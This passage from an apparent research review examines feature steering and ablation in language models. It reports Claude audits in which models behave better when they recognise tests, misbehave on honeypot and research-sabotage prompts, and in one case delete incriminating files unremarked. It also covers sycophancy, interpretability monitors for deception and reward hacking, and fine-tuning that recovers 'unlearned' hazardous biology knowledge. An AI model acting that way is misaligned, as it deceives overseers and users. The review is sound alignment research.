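|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | up to 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic concludes that the model behaves well partly because it recognises tests, but that it had also really improved. The same edits made an earlier snapshot misbehave much more than the final model, sometimes more than Sonnet 4, which supports both conclusions.

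Another possible explanation is that a vector mixes awareness of testing with something ethical, though neither the prompts nor the texts that activate the SAE features mention ethics. The edit may also have weakened the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing it, whereas an unedited model usually discusses its actions when it misbehaves.

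The researchers also checked whether the features matter when the model's activations aren't edited. They sampled 1,000 responses from the earlier snapshot and looked at those that didn't mention testing. The activations of the four features predicted only slightly better than chance which of these responses were misaligned. So the model probably uses these features in ordinary processing, but they explain little of why it misbehaves only some of the time.

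Here the edit exposes a weakness in the test, which Anthropic recommends correcting with more realistic testing. The edit itself could not be the remedy, because it makes the model behave worse.

### What later audits edited and what they only read

Later audits have used a wider mix of tools. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't say so. This method was used to read the model's activations, and it didn't involve SAE features.

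Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a separate section on such internal analyses. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, the researchers trained an SAE about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradient attribution to find features that mattered causally. *Section 4b*, another summary, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts during training and, without making any edits, checked them for SAE features related to deception, cheating on rewards and evaluation awareness.

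The Mythos Preview audit also included edits. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the researchers suppressed internal representations of being tested to see whether the model's behaviour changed. They used SAE features alongside other probes, so this is best counted as evidence about steering in general, not about SAE features in particular.

Meanwhile, the problem of evaluation awareness has grown. Anthropic's June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5 found significant rates of it, including some that the model did not put into words. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each audit transcript and a judge scored it. In 43 percent of transcripts, the score indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice, up from 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure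 the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The objection is a good one, because a judge who connects an internal reading to a choice is still interpreting a correlation, however good the tools are. Suppressing the representation and rerunning the transcript, as in the Sonnet 4.5 audit, would give an estimate of its effect on the choice. This test would need the same care with random controls and possible damage to the model's reasoning.

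### Flattery and the presence of a listener

In *No Matter Who You Are* (October 2026), Sun, Jun and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with and flatter users. They suspected that it comes from addressivity, meaning that a chat model's text is directed at someone, while a base model just continues a document.

They looked for SAE features of addressivity in the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They made pairs of inputs that differed only in one of three cues: the chat format, an instruction to respond to someone rather than continue a text, or an opinion given in the first person rather than the third. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of the model's answers and took the features whose averages differed most in each direction.

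Before steering, Sun and colleagues tested whether the directions were involved in recognising a listener. They removed each direction from every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream, so that no component could write along it. In most cases, the model then got worse at identifying who was being addressed in a conversation with several speakers. This edit is a permanent counterpart of ablation, though they used it only as a test.

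They then steered with the features, keeping the strength low enough that accuracy on MMLU fell by no more than 5 percent. The table gives results for the chat version of Llama with the features for the second cue, which had the strongest effects overall.

| Measure | No steering | Towards a listener | Away from a listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 72.1% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
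| Validates people who ask if they behaved badly (score) | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Accepts those people's framing (score) | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Turns before it first changes sides in a debate | 2.77 | 2.17 | 3.46 |

Across all features and measures, 58 of 60 comparisons in Gemma's chat version and 54 of 60 in Llama's were significant and in the expected direction. In the base versions, this was true of 0 of 32 comparisons for Gemma and 4 of 32 for Llama. Random features at the same layer and strength had no such effect. The Llama comparisons aren't all independent, because the same feature ranked highest for two of the cues.

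Sun and colleagues steered "away from a listener" by adding a different feature, one that is more active when the cue is absent, rather than by subtracting the listener feature. As with the assistant persona, they reduced the fault by strengthening something else.

A separate ablation experiment comes closer to testing the causal chain. Sun and colleagues set an addressivity feature to zero and measured the activation of a sycophancy feature. On questions about people's conduct, that activation fell by 74 percent in Gemma's chat version and by 100 percent in Llama's. On factual questions, it fell by 98 percent in Llama but rose by 11 percent in Gemma. The proposed mechanism therefore fits Llama better than Gemma.

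The edit corrects sycophancy much better in personal advice than on factual questions. Under pressure, the steered Llama still gave up two in three of its correct answers, while the base version gave up 48 percent. Negative steering did no meaningful harm to conversation quality or instruction following, but Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't develop a practical remedy. They did rule out an easy one, because Gemma base models trained to address "John" instead of "user" were about as sycophantic towards other names.

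### Is dangerous knowledge erased or hidden?

Suppressing features could also keep a model from using specific knowledge, such as biology that would help someone build a weapon. Farrell, Lau and Conmy tried this on two small Gemma chat models in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* (2024). They looked for SAE features that, when suppressed, made the models answer multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology incorrectly.

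Changing a single biology feature could remove the model's knowledge of the answers to some questions, with few side effects outside biology. This required setting the feature to a negative value, because setting it to zero didn't work. Changing many features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of RMU, an existing method that changes the model's weights so that its activations on hazardous text become useless.

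This doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. An edit made while the model runs doesn't change the weights, so removing the edit brings the answers back. That matters little if the developer controls the servers, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the edit out. The failure of zero-ablation also suggests that the models held the knowledge outside these features as well, much as Cho and colleagues found with single-word features.

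Changing the weights doesn't guarantee that knowledge is erased either. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and others fine-tuned a model treated with RMU on ten unrelated examples and recovered most of the hazardous ability, so RMU had mostly hidden the knowledge. Removing a feature's direction from the weights, as Sun and colleagues did for addressivity, would need to pass the same test to count as erasure. A low multiple-choice score isn't enough evidence, since the edit can disrupt the model's answers without removing the knowledge.

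### Temporary tests and lasting remedies

An edit used as a test has to change the fault in the expected direction, and by more than a random edit would. The researcher can run it for an afternoon on a few hundred prompts, and some damage to other abilities is acceptable if the researcher measures it. An edit used as a fix has to work on every input for as long as the model is in use.

Six of the cases above used edits only as tests: the three publications on persona features, the audits of Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview, and the sycophancy study. Researchers tried edits as remedies in SHIFT, the unlearning experiments, and the refusal experiment on Phi-3 Mini. Only SHIFT removed the fault without serious side effects, and none of the three involved a product in public use.

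SHIFT probably succeeded because a classifier performs only one task. Marks and colleagues could delete 55 of the 67 features in the classifier's circuit because no other task depended on them. In a general chat model, a feature for gender is irrelevant to judging someone's profession but necessary for writing about their family, so deleting it everywhere would create new faults.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, recounts that in June 2026 Anthropic planned to steer the model and alter requests in a narrow set of cases, without telling users, to keep it from helping with the development of frontier AI models. After strong objections, Anthropic changed the plan within 48 hours, and such requests now go openly to a weaker model. Steering can use many kinds of vector, so the episode isn't evidence about SAE features. But it does show a practical drawback of steering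 as a safeguard, since users can't tell when it is affecting their answers.

A milder run-time edit would limit an activation only when it passes a threshold. Neuronpedia (2026), a site for exploring features, hosts a demonstration of this based on Anthropic's research on an "assistant axis". The capped model is less prone to drift into harmful or sycophantic behaviour, though it is "not unbreakable", according to the site. Unlike a constant edit at every token, a similar cap on an SAE feature would leave the activations on most ordinary text unchanged.

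The results on GPT-4o come closest to a direct comparison between a feature edit and retraining. Raising the assistant persona feature brought misalignment below 1 percent, and a short round of fine-tuning on secure code brought it to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning needs no SAE and adds no computation when the model runs. To justify a permanent feature edit instead, researchers would have to show that it preserves other abilities better or corrects a fault for which nobody has the right training data.
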